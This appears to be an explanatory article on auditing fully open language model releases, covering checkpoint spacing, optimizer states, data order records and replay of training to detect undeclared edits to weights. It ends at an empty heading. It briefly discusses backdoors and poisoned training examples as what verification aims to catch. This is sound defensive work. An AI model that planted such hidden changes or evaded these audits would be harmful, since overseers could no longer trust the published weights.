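# Fully open language model releases: checkpoints, logs and data order as a check on published weights

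## What a fully open release is and what an auditor wants from it

A trained language model is a file of numbers, usually billions of them. These numbers, called weights, determine what text the model produces. Most developers who give their models away publish little besides that file. A few make fully open releases, which also include the training text, the order in which it was used, the code, the logs and copies of the weights from many points during training. An outsider can then repeat part of the training and check whether it produces the published weights.

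### How a training run works

Training starts from random weights, with which the model produces gibberish. The developer picks a seed, a number that the training program uses to generate the run's random choices, including the starting weights. The program then feeds the model text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), one batch at a time. The Pythia models, which the grassroots research group EleutherAI released in 2023, used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). At every position, the model assigns probabilities to the next token. The program scores these against the actual next token, works out which small change to each weight would improve the score (the gradient), and adjusts every weight slightly. Processing one batch this way is called a step, and a Pythia model took 143,000 steps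 and read roughly 300 billion tokens.

How far the weights move depends on the learning rate and on a memory of earlier gradients. In Adam, the training algorithm behind most of the models discussed here, the update for a single weight w is, leaving out some refinements,

w_new = w_old − η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages m and v make up the optimizer state. Anyone who wants to continue a run exactly needs them as well as the weights, because the same batch with a different m and v produces a different update.

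The learning rate changes during the run. In *Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) report that the rate for OLMo, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), rises for 5,000 steps and then falls linearly to a tenth of its peak. A thousand steps near the peak can therefore move the weights much further than a thousand steps near the end, which matters when judging whether a given movement looks normal.

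The training program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A segment is the training between two consecutive published checkpoints. For a base model, the final file is the last checkpoint. Many runs end with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data, usually with a falling learning rate. A chatbot then goes through post-training, which trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages change the weights.

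### Degrees of openness

An open-weight release contains the final weights and perhaps a report. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) complain in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers often market such models as "open source", and propose ranking releases by their contents. Class III, the lowest, covers the model's architecture, its final weights and optimizer state, and basic documentation. Class II adds the code for training and evaluation. Class I, which they call Open Science, adds the datasets, the code that prepared them, and the intermediate checkpoints.

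LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024) requires developers of Class I releases to include checkpoints and optimizer states "from key intermediate stages of training along with the log files". This covers most of what an auditor wants, but leaves some gaps. The specification does not say how many stages count as key, so a run with five widely spaced checkpoints could qualify as well as one with five hundred. It does not list data order as a separate component. Developers also classify their own releases, and the community has to dispute any wrong labels. An auditor can therefore use a Class I label to see which files should be present, but would still have to check that the files match one another.

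Open-source releases document pretraining much more fully than open-weight ones. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 releases against 24 requirements about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.2 requirements on average, and the 14 open-source releases met 16.1. Every open-source release provided access to training code and enough information to replicate the data, while no open-weight release provided either. This difference is partly built into the comparison, because access to code and data helped determine how each release was classified. Ul Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases in the same family, and the score fell in 11 of 24 comparisons and rose in only six. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 lost credit on three requirements and gained it on three others. An auditor therefore has to check what each new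 release includes, even if the developer documented its previous model well.

### From Pythia to Olmicro

Earlier projects had published data and some checkpoints, but Pythia set the pattern. It released sixteen models, all trained on public data in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. Liu, Qiao and colleagues made this practice a general programme in *LLM360* (December 2023). They released two models of about 7 billion weights, Amber and CrystalCoder, and committed to publishing every checkpoint saved during training, along with optimizer states, logs and the exact data. Ai2's OLMo followed in early 2024 with hundreds of checkpoints and enough material to reconstruct each batch.

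Ai2 has since published the most releases of this kind. In its *Olmo 3* announcement of November 2025, Ai2 promised the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint and dataset, and counted Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus among other fully open models. Such releases take up a lot of storage. In August 2026 Ai2 (2026) reported that Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models, had roughly tripled Ai2's storage to nearly two petabytes. In September Gensyn released Open-1B, a model designed so that outsiders can recompute any training step exactly. On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints by the count in PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026). The best-known commercial models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, remain closed, and even their weights are not public.

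Of these developers, only Open-1B's were thinking mainly of auditors. Biderman and colleagues wanted to know how models develop during training, and used their checkpoints to study memorization and gender bias. Groeneveld and colleagues aimed to support the scientific study of language models. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents the new suite as a controlled way to study how models learn. LLM360's developers did describe their models as "fully auditable" in *Crystal* (2024), on the grounds that all the data is available. Having the data lets a reader inspect what went into the model, but doesn't yet establish that nothing else did.

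Checking the weights is a later use of the same files, so auditors have to work with choices made for other reasons. Pythia, for example, has ten checkpoints within the first 512 steps, at doubling intervals, which helps researchers study early learning. After that, it has one every thousand steps. An auditor worried about a late change to the weights would have spaced them differently.

### The auditor's question

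An auditor wants to know whether the declared data and code alone produced the published weights. A change to the weights that the published data and code do not account for is an undeclared edit. How hard it is to find depends a good deal on who made it.

A third party might download a model, alter it and upload the result under the old name or a similar one. Altered copies are common, mostly for innocent reasons. People fine-tune, compress and merge open-weight models all the time, often without documenting where the result came from (Thakur and Khoury, 2026, *Training Leaves Traces*). An auditor can compare the copy with the publisher's original, and if the files differ, someone has changed the copy. If the copy's ancestry is in doubt, Thakur and Khoury offer a test that uses only the weights. In a case study on public relatives of LLaMA-2, it correctly separated three related checkpoints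 from seven unrelated ones. Neither check requires training data or records of the original run.

If the publisher altered the original file, the auditor has no unaltered copy to compare it with, and an exact match between the download and the publisher's file proves only that the download worked. The same problem arises if an intruder or a rogue employee tampered with the weights before release, or if someone made an honest mistake, such as mislabelling a file or failing to record a restart.

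A fully open release lets an auditor replay part of the training run. The auditor loads one published checkpoint with its optimizer state, runs the declared code on the declared batches, and compares the result with the next published checkpoint. An open-weight release does not allow this because it provides only one set of weights, with no earlier checkpoint to start from.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, require a replay to be very exact. They worry about undisclosed data, injected biases and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers), and cite earlier research in which a small number of training examples was enough to plant a backdoor. They think an approximate check could miss such a change, and conclude that even today's open-source models are not fully verifiable. Their worry is reasonable, but it leaves open how much an approximate check would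 catch, which depends on how closely a replay of an honestly reported training run agrees with the published weights.

### Why an honest replay does not match exactly

Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format widely used for training, can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258.

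(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

More precise formats postpone the problem without removing it. In the ordinary 32-bit format the same thing happens with 16,777,216 in place of 256.

A training step contains an enormous number of such sums, and the graphics processors (GPUs) that compute them do not always add the terms in the same order. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the partial results in a pattern that depends on the hardware. Ortega, Decker and Boneville explain on Gensyn's blog that fixing the order would slow the computation, so manufacturers and programmers generally leave it free. The seed sets the starting weights and the data order, but not the order of these sums. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that two runs from the same seed can therefore still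 differ.

Most training software has a deterministic mode, which makes a computation give the same result every time on the same machine. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from reproducibility, which means getting bit-for-bit identical results on different hardware. An auditor usually needs reproducibility, because the publisher trained on a large cluster and the auditor has whatever GPUs they can rent.

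The discrepancy begins in the last digits of a few sums. It changes the weights, which slightly changes the gradients at the next step, so the difference can grow during the run. The replay error is the distance between the replayed and published weights when nobody has changed anything. An auditor needs a way to measure this distance and has to choose a tolerance, the largest replay error they will accept as honest.

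### Two measures of distance

Treat all the weights of a model as one long list of numbers, w, and the replayed weights as another, w′. The length (or norm) of a list, written ‖w‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative L2 distance is the length of the difference divided by the length of the reference:

d = ‖w′ − w‖ / ‖w‖

Suppose a model has just two weights, published as (3, 4) and replayed as (3, 4.5). The difference, (0, 0.5), has length 0.5, and the published pair has length 5, so the relative L2 distance is 0.5/5 = 0.1, or 10 percent.

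Cosine similarity compares direction and ignores length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by both lengths. For the pairs above that is (9 + 18) / (5 × 5.408), or about 0.998. The pair (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4), even though every weight has doubled and the relative distance is 1. The pair (−4, 3) is at right angles to (3, 4), with a cosine similarity of 0 and a relative distance of √2, about 1.41. Two long lists of unrelated random numbers, centred on zero and of equal length, are almost always close to right angles, so an auditor would expect a relative distance near 1.41 between two models with unrelated starting weights.

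When the two lists of weights have the same norm, relative distance d and cosine similarity are related by d² = 2(1 − cosine). Small discrepancies are easier to see in the relative distance, since a cosine similarity of 0.9999 corresponds to a relative distance of 1.4 percent. Both measures pool every weight in the model, which can hide a change confined to a small part of it, so it makes sense to compute them for each layer as well.

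*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) applies these measures to released checkpoints of three models related to the 160-million-weight Pythia. The three supposedly shared that model's data order but had different starting weights. At step 0 their weights differed from the original's by a relative distance of about √2, but at step 1 they matched the original's exactly. A single training step could not have closed that gap, so something had apparently reset the weights after the first save, and the three models had the original's starting weights after all. This looks like an accident rather than tampering. Finding it required no retraining, but it did require two published checkpoints only one step apart.

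## Checkpoints and optimizer states in the main releases

To replay a segment of training, an auditor needs two checkpoints from the same run, the optimizer state for the earlier one, and enough compute to repeat the training between them. Fully open releases differ a good deal in how closely they space their checkpoints and which optimizer states they include. The table compares Pythia and LLM360 with Ai2's releases, which include DataDecide, a suite of small models trained on 25 different data mixes. M and B stand for million and billion, and a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

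| Release | Model sizes | Checkpoints | Spacing in steps | Spacing in tokens | Step 0 | Optimizer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M to 12B | 154 per model | doubling up to 512, then 1,000 | 2.1B after step 1,000 | yes | — |
| LLM360 (Amber, CrystalCoder) | about 7B | every one saved | — | — | — | promised |
| OLMo 1 | 1B, 7B | over 500 per model | 1,000 | about 4B | — | — |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1B | 267 | about 10,000 in pretraining, 1,000 in mid-training | about 21B, then 2.1B | yes | yes, at least for the last pretraining checkpoint |
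| OLMo 2 7B | 7B | about 900 in pretraining (estimate) | mostly 1,000 | 4.2B | earliest listed is step 150 | — |
| OLMo 3 | 7B, 32B | — | — | — | yes (7B) | — |
| DataDecide, largest models | 1B | at least 29 per run | 2,500 or less | 3.6B or less | yes | no |
| Olmicro | 275M to 2.7B | 1,707 in all | 1,000, or 5,000 in part of the last stage | — | — | — |

### Steps and tokens between checkpoints

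Biderman and colleagues saved Pythia's starting weights, then checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. The first 512 steps make up less than 0.4 percent of the run but hold 11 of its 154 checkpoints. The segments from step 0 to 1 and from step 1 to 2 are each a single training step, so replaying one takes about a thousandth of the computation of a 1,000-step segment, which covers 2.1 billion tokens, or 0.7 percent of the run.

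The amount of text in a step varies with model size. Based on the step and token counts in Ai2's checkpoint names, OLMo 2 training uses about 2.1 million tokens per step for the 1B model, 4.2 million for the 7B and 8.4 million for the 13B. The computation in a step grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens. An auditor would therefore need nearly four times as much computation for a 1,000-step segment of the 13B model as for one of the 7B model.

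A developer can also save many more checkpoints than it publishes. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) counts 267 public checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B and reports that Ai2 saves one at least every 1,000 steps. Pretraining took 1,907,359 steps, so Ai2 would have saved at least 1,900 checkpoints, most of which cannot be public. Ai2 then ran the mid-training stage three times with different seeds. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated this stage with some of the text replaced and compared their model with Ai2's at 24 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps and one at the end. If all three of Ai2's runs have 24 public checkpoints, they account for 72 of the 267, leaving 195 for pretraining, or about one every 10,000 steps. The mid-training checkpoints would then be as close together as Pythia's, in both steps and tokens, but the pretraining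 checkpoints would be about ten times as far apart.

OLMo 2 7B has many more checkpoints, at less regular intervals. In *Stage clarifications*, a Hugging Face discussion, a user called Neelectric found that most are 1,000 steps apart, with extra ones at steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 2,150, and none at seven expected steps, including 100,000 and 672,000. Someone replying for Ai2 said that no strict rule requires 1,000-step intervals. Neelectric described the script behind the list as rough, so some of the gaps may not be real. Where a checkpoint really is missing, the auditor has to replay 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. Gaps like these are probably accidental, but it makes sense to list them before choosing which segments to test.

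The earliest step on Neelectric's list is 150, when the model had read about 0.63 billion tokens. In *Why don't the available checkpoints start from a lower amount of steps*, another user, user09180912480, asked why the 13B model has no comparably early checkpoints. OLMo 3 has a similar gap. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) analyses the 7B model's weights at step 0, so those are public. But in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) wanted a checkpoint from around 100 million tokens, by which point Pythia models have begun to learn word endings, and found none near there for OLMo 3. If OLMo 3 7B reads about 4.2 million tokens per step, it reaches that point after about 24 steps.

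Ai2 later added early checkpoints for OLMo 2 1B in *OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training*, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. They come from a second run that began with the same starting weights, and Ai2 warns that they are not identical to the original run's checkpoints because training is non-deterministic. An auditor therefore cannot replay training from the original checkpoint at step 10,000 and compare the result with the new checkpoint at step 11,000. That comparison would mix two runs, so even an honest publisher would fail it. Both sets include checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so anyone can measure how far the runs had diverged at those steps.

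In its *OLMo* announcement, Ai2 promised more than 500 checkpoints for each first-generation base model, one every 1,000 steps, or about every 4 billion tokens in a run of 2 trillion. DataDecide's checkpoints are at most 2,500 steps apart, since Chang and colleagues compared their own reruns with a DataDecide model at that interval over a run of 69,369 steps and 100 billion tokens. Olmicro's 1,707 checkpoints cover five model sizes and three stages. According to Ai2's announcement, they are 1,000 steps apart, except that the four smaller models have one every 5,000 steps during the final stage, which extends the length of text the model can handle.

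### What the optimizer remembers

Closely spaced checkpoints are of limited use to an auditor who has only the weights. The usual training algorithm is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks each weight slightly at every step. For a single weight w with gradient g at step t, it first updates two running averages:

m_t = β₁ · m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

Both averages start at zero and are too small at first, so the algorithm scales them up:

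m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t)  and  v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

It then changes the weight:

w_t = w_{t−1} − η_t · [ m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε) + λ · w_{t−1} ]

Here β₁ and β₂ set how much of the old averages to keep, and λ sets how strongly the weight shrinks. The other symbols mean the same as in the simpler formula for Adam. In OLMo 2 1B's mid-training, β₁ is 0.9, β₂ is 0.95 and λ is 0.1 for everything except the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token). The learning rate multiplies the whole bracket, so the weights stop changing when the rate is zero. Banaei and colleagues found that this happens for the last 11 of the stage's 23,852 updates, because the schedule reaches zero slightly early.

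An example shows the effect of losing m and v. Suppose one weight at a late checkpoint has m = 0.1 and v = 1, and its next gradient is −1. In the original run, m becomes 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 1 = −0.01 and v stays at 1, so the weight rises by 0.01η, ignoring the shrinking term, which is the same in both cases. An auditor who has only the weights has to restart both averages at zero. After the scaling, m̂ is −1 and v̂ is 1, so the weight rises by η, a hundred times as far. The first update after a restart moves almost every weight by about the full learning rate, in a direction that depends on a single batch.

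If the auditor sets the averages to zero but keeps the old, large step count t, the scaling has almost no effect. The first update is then about 0.45η with β₂ at 0.95, and about 3.2η with β₂ at 0.999.

How long the averages remember depends only on β. A gradient from k steps ago enters the average with a factor of (1 − β)β^k, which gives these figures for common settings:

| β | Rough memory, 1/(1 − β) | Steps until half the old average is gone | Steps until 99 percent is gone |
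|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 14 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 | about 4,600 |

With OLMo 2's mid-training settings, the effect of a restart on the optimizer state nearly disappears after 90 steps, less than a tenth of a 1,000-step segment. The replay still differs from the original run, because those 90 steps changed the weights differently and every later gradient depends on the weights. With β₂ at 0.999, which Banaei and colleagues used for post-training, the restart's effect on v alone lasts more than four such segments.

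If the data order is public, an auditor could try to rebuild the averages by running the 90 batches before the checkpoint through the published weights, without updating them, and averaging the resulting gradients. This would only give an estimate, because the weights were changing when the true averages were computed. The estimate should be better late in a run, when the learning rate is low and the weights hardly move in 90 steps, but it would still add some error to the replay. At β₂ = 0.999, the auditor would need thousands of batches, over which the weights would have changed more.

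An auditor can start from weights alone at step 0, because both of the optimizer's averages are zero there. This is why the step-0 column in the table matters. For Pythia, the auditor can check all the short early segments this way by replaying them in one continuous run from step 0. Weights are also enough wherever a developer restarts the optimizer. For OLMo 2 1B, mid-training continues with the averages from pretraining, but instruction tuning starts from a file that contains only weights.

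A replay from step 0 requires the step-0 file that the run used. In the three Pythia relatives whose weights changed abruptly between step 0 and step 1, a replay from the published step 0 would fail immediately. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also checked whether training continued from the step-1 weights. It used the padding rows, which fill up the vocabulary table and do not correspond to any real token, so training barely changes their direction. In all three models, each padding row at the end of training had a cosine similarity above 0.999999997 with the same row at step 1. The later checkpoints therefore seem to descend from step 1, and an auditor could start there if the optimizer state for that step were available.

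Of the releases in the table, DataDecide is the clearest case of a missing optimizer state. Chang and colleagues report that Ai2 released no optimizer states or training settings with the checkpoints, and that they had to rebuild the settings from Ai2's scripts. Some runs of the smaller models had gone far past their planned length. One with 150 million weights had reached 351,260 steps, while a sister run stopped at 38,157. The longer runs may have had a different learning rate at the step where Chang and colleagues compared the runs, but without optimizer states they could not tell whether this was so.

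For OLMo 2 1B, by contrast, Banaei and colleagues downloaded the last pretraining checkpoint in Ai2's own format, including both of the optimizer's averages, and continued training from it. The copy on Hugging Face matched it bit for bit in the four blocks of weights they compared. An auditor who looked only at the Hugging Face copy could easily miss the optimizer state, because Ai2 hosts the full version elsewhere. For Olmicro, Ai2 writes that researchers can use the checkpoints to resume training runs. This suggests the averages are available, but people also resume from weights alone and accept a different result, so an auditor would have to check the files.

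### What it costs to keep everything

Optimizer states are large, which is one likely reason why developers leave them out. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 GB. For exact continuation, an auditor needs the weights in 32 bits, at 4 bytes each, and both averages in the same format:

7 billion × (4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 84 GB

A thousand checkpoints take about 14 TB in the small format and 84 TB in the full one. Ai2's nearly two petabytes of storage on Hugging Face would hold about 23 such sets in the full format.

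*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), which describes Ai2's current training software, reports that a full checkpoint of a model with 166.7 billion parameters takes 1,863 GiB. That is about 2 TB, or almost exactly 12 bytes per parameter. Everything else needed to resume training, including step counters, the position in the data, the state of the random-number generator and the configuration, fits into less than 0.04 GiB. A developer who cannot afford to host optimizer states can still publish these smaller items.

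A publisher can save storage by releasing full checkpoints less often than weights. For a 7B model, it could release 16-bit weights every 1,000 steps and a full checkpoint every 10,000 steps. A run with 1,000 checkpoints would then take 900 × 14 GB plus 100 × 84 GB, or 21 TB, a quarter of the storage needed if every checkpoint were full. An auditor could replay training from any full checkpoint and compare the results with the weights published along the way. Replaying one segment would also need a fairly small download, 84 GB for the starting checkpoint and 14 GB for the weights to compare.

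The 16-bit files lose some information. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. OLMo 2 1B's mid-training starts with a learning rate of about 0.000074, so a single update usually moves a weight of that size by less than the gap, and the published, rounded number may not change. Rounded weights are good enough for comparing the end of a long segment, but a replay that starts from them begins with an error in almost every weight.

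### Changes that are not training steps

A published file can also come from an operation that no amount of training would reproduce. The most common one in these releases is averaging. For OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 ran mid-training three times from the same checkpoint and then combined the three results, a method known as model souping. In a plain average, each weight of the combined model is

w = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

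An auditor can check an averaged model far more easily than a training segment. They download the three endpoints, average them and compare the result with the published file. This takes no data or training, and any difference beyond rounding needs an explanation. But the publisher has to release every input and state the mixing proportions. Ai2 published the mid-training branches for both the 1B and the 7B model. An averaged model has no optimizer state, so any later training has to restart the optimizer's running averages or use a rule for combining the old ones.

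OLMo 2 1B shows why it is worth checking how the published files relate to each other. Banaei and colleagues found that its main file, the default download, matches neither the last pretraining checkpoint nor the endpoint of any of the three mid-training runs. Chang and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to reproduce Ai2's post-training. They fine-tuned the main file with Ai2's recipe, and the resulting model was at a Euclidean distance of 4,955 from Ai2's, while two of their own runs with different seeds were only 42.6 apart. Ai2 had actually fine-tuned the endpoint of one of the mid-training runs.

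The main file probably comes from a different training run and is not the average of the three runs. Chang and colleagues found a cosine similarity near 0 between the main file and Ai2's fine-tuned model in the parts they examined. Three short runs from a common checkpoint, at a low learning rate, should stay fairly close to one another and to their average. A similarity near 0 suggests unrelated starting weights. This may well be a harmless mix-up during uploading, and neither group suggests tampering. Still, the release's 267 checkpoints do not lead to the file that most users download, and an auditor who successfully replayed every segment would have learned nothing about that file.

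Format conversion is less of a worry. Developers often train in one file format and publish in another, but converting between them mostly means renaming and splitting blocks of numbers. An auditor can repeat the conversion and compare the files. Banaei and colleagues converted the endpoint of one mid-training run with Ai2's script and got weight files byte-for-byte identical to those on Hugging Face.

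If the layout changes too much to compare the weights directly, the auditor can compare the two versions' outputs. Chang and colleagues did this after converting DataDecide's models. In 32-bit arithmetic, the raw scores for the next token differed by at most 0.00042, and both versions ranked the same token first at every position. Matching outputs are good evidence that a conversion worked, but weaker evidence than matching weights, because a change could affect only inputs that the auditor did not try. The comparison is also less exact at lower precision. Banaei and colleagues ran two implementations of OLMo 2 on identical weights and got identical results in 32-bit arithmetic on a CPU, but slightly different ones in bfloat16 on a GPU.

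Changing the number of GPUs can also require rearranging a checkpoint, because large training runs split the weights and averages across machines. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* describes a checkpoint format that does not depend on how the original run split them. This helps auditors, who will usually have fewer GPUs than the publisher. Banaei and colleagues, for example, used 16 GPUs for a stage that Ai2 had run on 256.

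### Whether Ai2 will keep training from scratch

Most of the releases in the table come from Ai2, so auditors depend heavily on its plans. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Nathan Lambert recalls that changes at the institute were clearly coming after OLMo 3, and that he never got another big post-training project started there. But Ai2's own publications from autumn 2026 point to more training from scratch. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, calls the new software "one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo", Ai2's main model family. On November 30 Ai2 also released Olmicro, a set of five small models that it had pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens each.

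It is harder to predict whether the next models will come with as many checkpoints. Ai2 designed the new software for models of up to about a trillion parameters. Even for a model with 166.7 billion parameters, a thousand full checkpoints would take about two petabytes, as much as Ai2's entire allowance on Hugging Face. For models of that size, Ai2 would have to space the checkpoints more widely, leave out most of the optimizer states or find much more storage.

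## Data order, training logs and file hashes

A replay must train the model on the same text in the same order as the original run. If the auditor trains on different batches, the replay will not reproduce the published weights, even if the publisher was honest. The auditor therefore needs a reliable record of the data order and, ideally, some evidence that the publisher's run followed it.

### From documents to batches

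For the first OLMo models, Groeneveld and colleagues joined the tokens of all documents end to end, with a special token after each document, and cut the result into chunks of 2,048 tokens. A chunk can contain the end of one document and the start of the next. The training program numbers the chunks, uses the seed to shuffle the numbers, and takes the next batch from the shuffled list at each step.

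Suppose there are 12 chunks, numbered 0 to 11, and each batch holds four. One seed might produce this list:

7, 2, 11, 0 | 5, 9, 1, 8 | 3, 10, 4, 6

Step 1 uses chunks 7, 2, 11 and 0. Two GPUs would process two chunks each, and four GPUs one each. The GPUs combine their gradients before the program updates the weights, so the number of GPUs affects the rounding but not which text is in the batch.

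OLMo 2 1B's mid-training works the same way on a larger scale. According to Banaei and colleagues, its 576 data files hold 51,491,007,838 tokens, which make 12,570,760 chunks of 4,096 tokens when the program cuts each file separately. About 2,040 tokens are left over per file. The program shuffles the chunk numbers once, with seed 42 and a standard random-number generator. At 512 chunks per step, and counting positions from zero, step u reads positions

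512 · (u − 1) to 512 · u − 1

of the shuffled list. After 23,852 steps the model has read 12,212,224 chunks, or 97.1 percent, and it never sees the rest. Pythia's standard models also stopped before the end of their data, after 300 billion of 334 billion tokens. Finding a document in the published data therefore doesn't prove that the model read it.

Some chunks appear in the data order but have no effect on the weights. OLMo's program ignores the loss on chunks in which the same string of up to 13 tokens occurs 32 or more times in a row. When Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into the training data, this filter removed 43 of the inserted chunks, and two documents had no effect. An auditor who rebuilt the order without the filter would train on text that the original run ignored.

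### How publishers record the order

Biderman and colleagues provide Pythia's data already tokenized, with a script that reproduces the original data loading and can display or save the batch for any step. The models saw the data in the same order regardless of the number of GPUs, which was 32 for the smallest model and 64 for the 1B. A dataset card, *pile preshuffled seeds*, offers ten more orders of the same data. Each is about 2.8 GB, in three files that index the documents, the samples and the shuffle.

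For OLMo 1, Ai2 published the shuffled list itself as an index file. To read a batch, the auditor multiplies the batch number by the batch size, goes to that position in the list, and looks up the next 2,048 chunk numbers in the data. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the list for 2 trillion tokens takes about 4 GB. A second pass through the data uses a new shuffle, which needs its own file. The 7B model was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens and has two files. The 1B model was trained on 3 trillion tokens but has only one, so it probably used a larger sample of the data. Each OLMo 1 checkpoint also includes the optimizer state and training state.

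An index file is of little use without the data it refers to. *This data is from 13B-en training*, another dataset card, provides the shuffled indices that the program generated when an English model's training first started. But the card gives the location of the text only as a directory on a computing cluster.

| Release | Record of the data order | Training log |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | tokenized data and a script that reads any batch | — |
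| OLMo 1 | index file for each pass through the data | linked |
| OLMo 2 | seed, list of data files and code | linked |
| DataDecide | seed and code, with settings rebuilt from Ai2's scripts | results on held-out text |

For OLMo 2, Ai2's README links to the configurations, data and logs but not to an index file, so an auditor has to regenerate the data order from the seed. The seed-42 run is labelled "ingredient 3" for the 1B model but "ingredient 1" for the 7B. For the 13B model, Ai2 lists a 300-billion-token run as ending at step 11,931, the same step as its 100-billion-token runs. At 8.4 million tokens per step, that comes to 100 billion tokens, so the listed step is probably a copying mistake, but it could lead an auditor to look for the wrong checkpoint.

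Ideally a publisher would provide both the seed and the index file. An index file alone could put any chunk at any position, and an outsider couldn't tell whether a program had shuffled the chunks. If public code and a declared seed produce the same order, the publisher can't have chosen the positions one by one. The index file still gives the auditor the original order if small differences in software make the same seed produce a different one.

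### What can change the order

OLMo's program gives each training step the same chunks of data regardless of the number of GPUs, but other programs may not. MosaicML's data-loading library, for example, divides the data into parts for shuffling. By default, it uses 64 parts for each machine in the initial run, so a publisher with 32 machines would get 2,048 parts, while an auditor starting afresh on one machine would get 64. The batch size per GPU also affects how the library divides the data, so the auditor needs to know both the number of parts and the batch size.

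A restart can also change the order if the program loses its place in the list, since it might then read some batches twice or skip others. Starting over is sometimes correct, as when OLMo 2 1B's mid-training begins with the data position set back to zero. After an interruption within mid-training, though, the program has to restore the position. Levanter's *Data Loader Design*, which documents another training library, describes a similar precaution for data preparation, in which the software records how many documents it has processed from each part so that it can resume where it stopped.

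The hardest case is when the owner of a source dataset withdraws it after training. OLMo's chunk numbers continue from one file to the next. MaxText, a training library that can read OLMo's data, stores a starting number for each file, and its documentation warns that the order of the files matters. If three files hold 4, 3 and 5 chunks, they start at numbers 0, 4 and 7. Without the second file, the third starts at 4, and the program shuffles nine numbers instead of twelve, so the same seed gives a completely different list.

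An auditor who has the original index file and the length of the missing file can keep the old numbering and leave gaps. But shuffling spreads every source across the whole run. If 1 percent of the chunks are missing, a batch of 512 lacks about five on average, and only about 0.6 percent of batches are complete (0.99⁵¹²). The auditor could replay almost no segment of the run exactly.

Ai2's newer software, OLMo-core, has more settings that an auditor must match, along with the seed, to reproduce the data order. Its source code allows three kinds of shuffle: across all sources together, within each source in turn, or within each source and then interleaved. Its *data loading* guide also describes packing whole documents into chunks instead of cutting the text at fixed lengths.

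### The audit of OLMo 2 1B's order

Banaei and colleagues did the most thorough outside check among these releases. They needed Ai2's data order to repeat mid-training with some documents replaced, so they computed it from Ai2's published seed, file list and code. They then wrote the data into 64 new files, arranged so that when the program shuffled them, each position would hold the chunk Ai2 had there or its replacement.

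After training, the researchers checked which data their program had read. The program had saved its complete shuffled list, which matched the one they had computed for the new files. It had also logged which chunks each GPU received, but those entries remained only for steps 18,001 to 23,852. With 16 GPUs, that makes 93,632 rows, all of which matched. The 12,414 inserted copies were all at their planned positions. The researchers also picked 3,700 unchanged positions at random, and the text at each was byte-identical to the official chunk.

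This is strong evidence that their own run used the intended data. The list covers the whole run, and the logged rows cover its last quarter. The random sample includes only 0.03 percent of the unchanged positions, but with no mismatch in 3,700 draws, the share of wrong positions is below about 3/3,700, or 0.08 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

None of these comparisons used a record of the batches Ai2's run read. The saved list came from Banaei and colleagues' own run, and they identified the "official" chunk for each position from the order they had computed. If Ai2 had trained on the data in a different order, every check would have given the same result. Still, the matches show that they understood how the program shuffles, so they very probably derived the order that Ai2's published settings produce.

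The run's 24 checkpoints provide evidence that Ai2 used those settings. Each contains a configuration that specifies seed 42 and, apart from file locations, the same data settings that Banaei and colleagues used. The training program normally saves these configurations during the run, so they are good evidence against an honest mix-up, but weaker evidence against deliberate deception, because a dishonest publisher could edit them.

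### Testing an order against the weights

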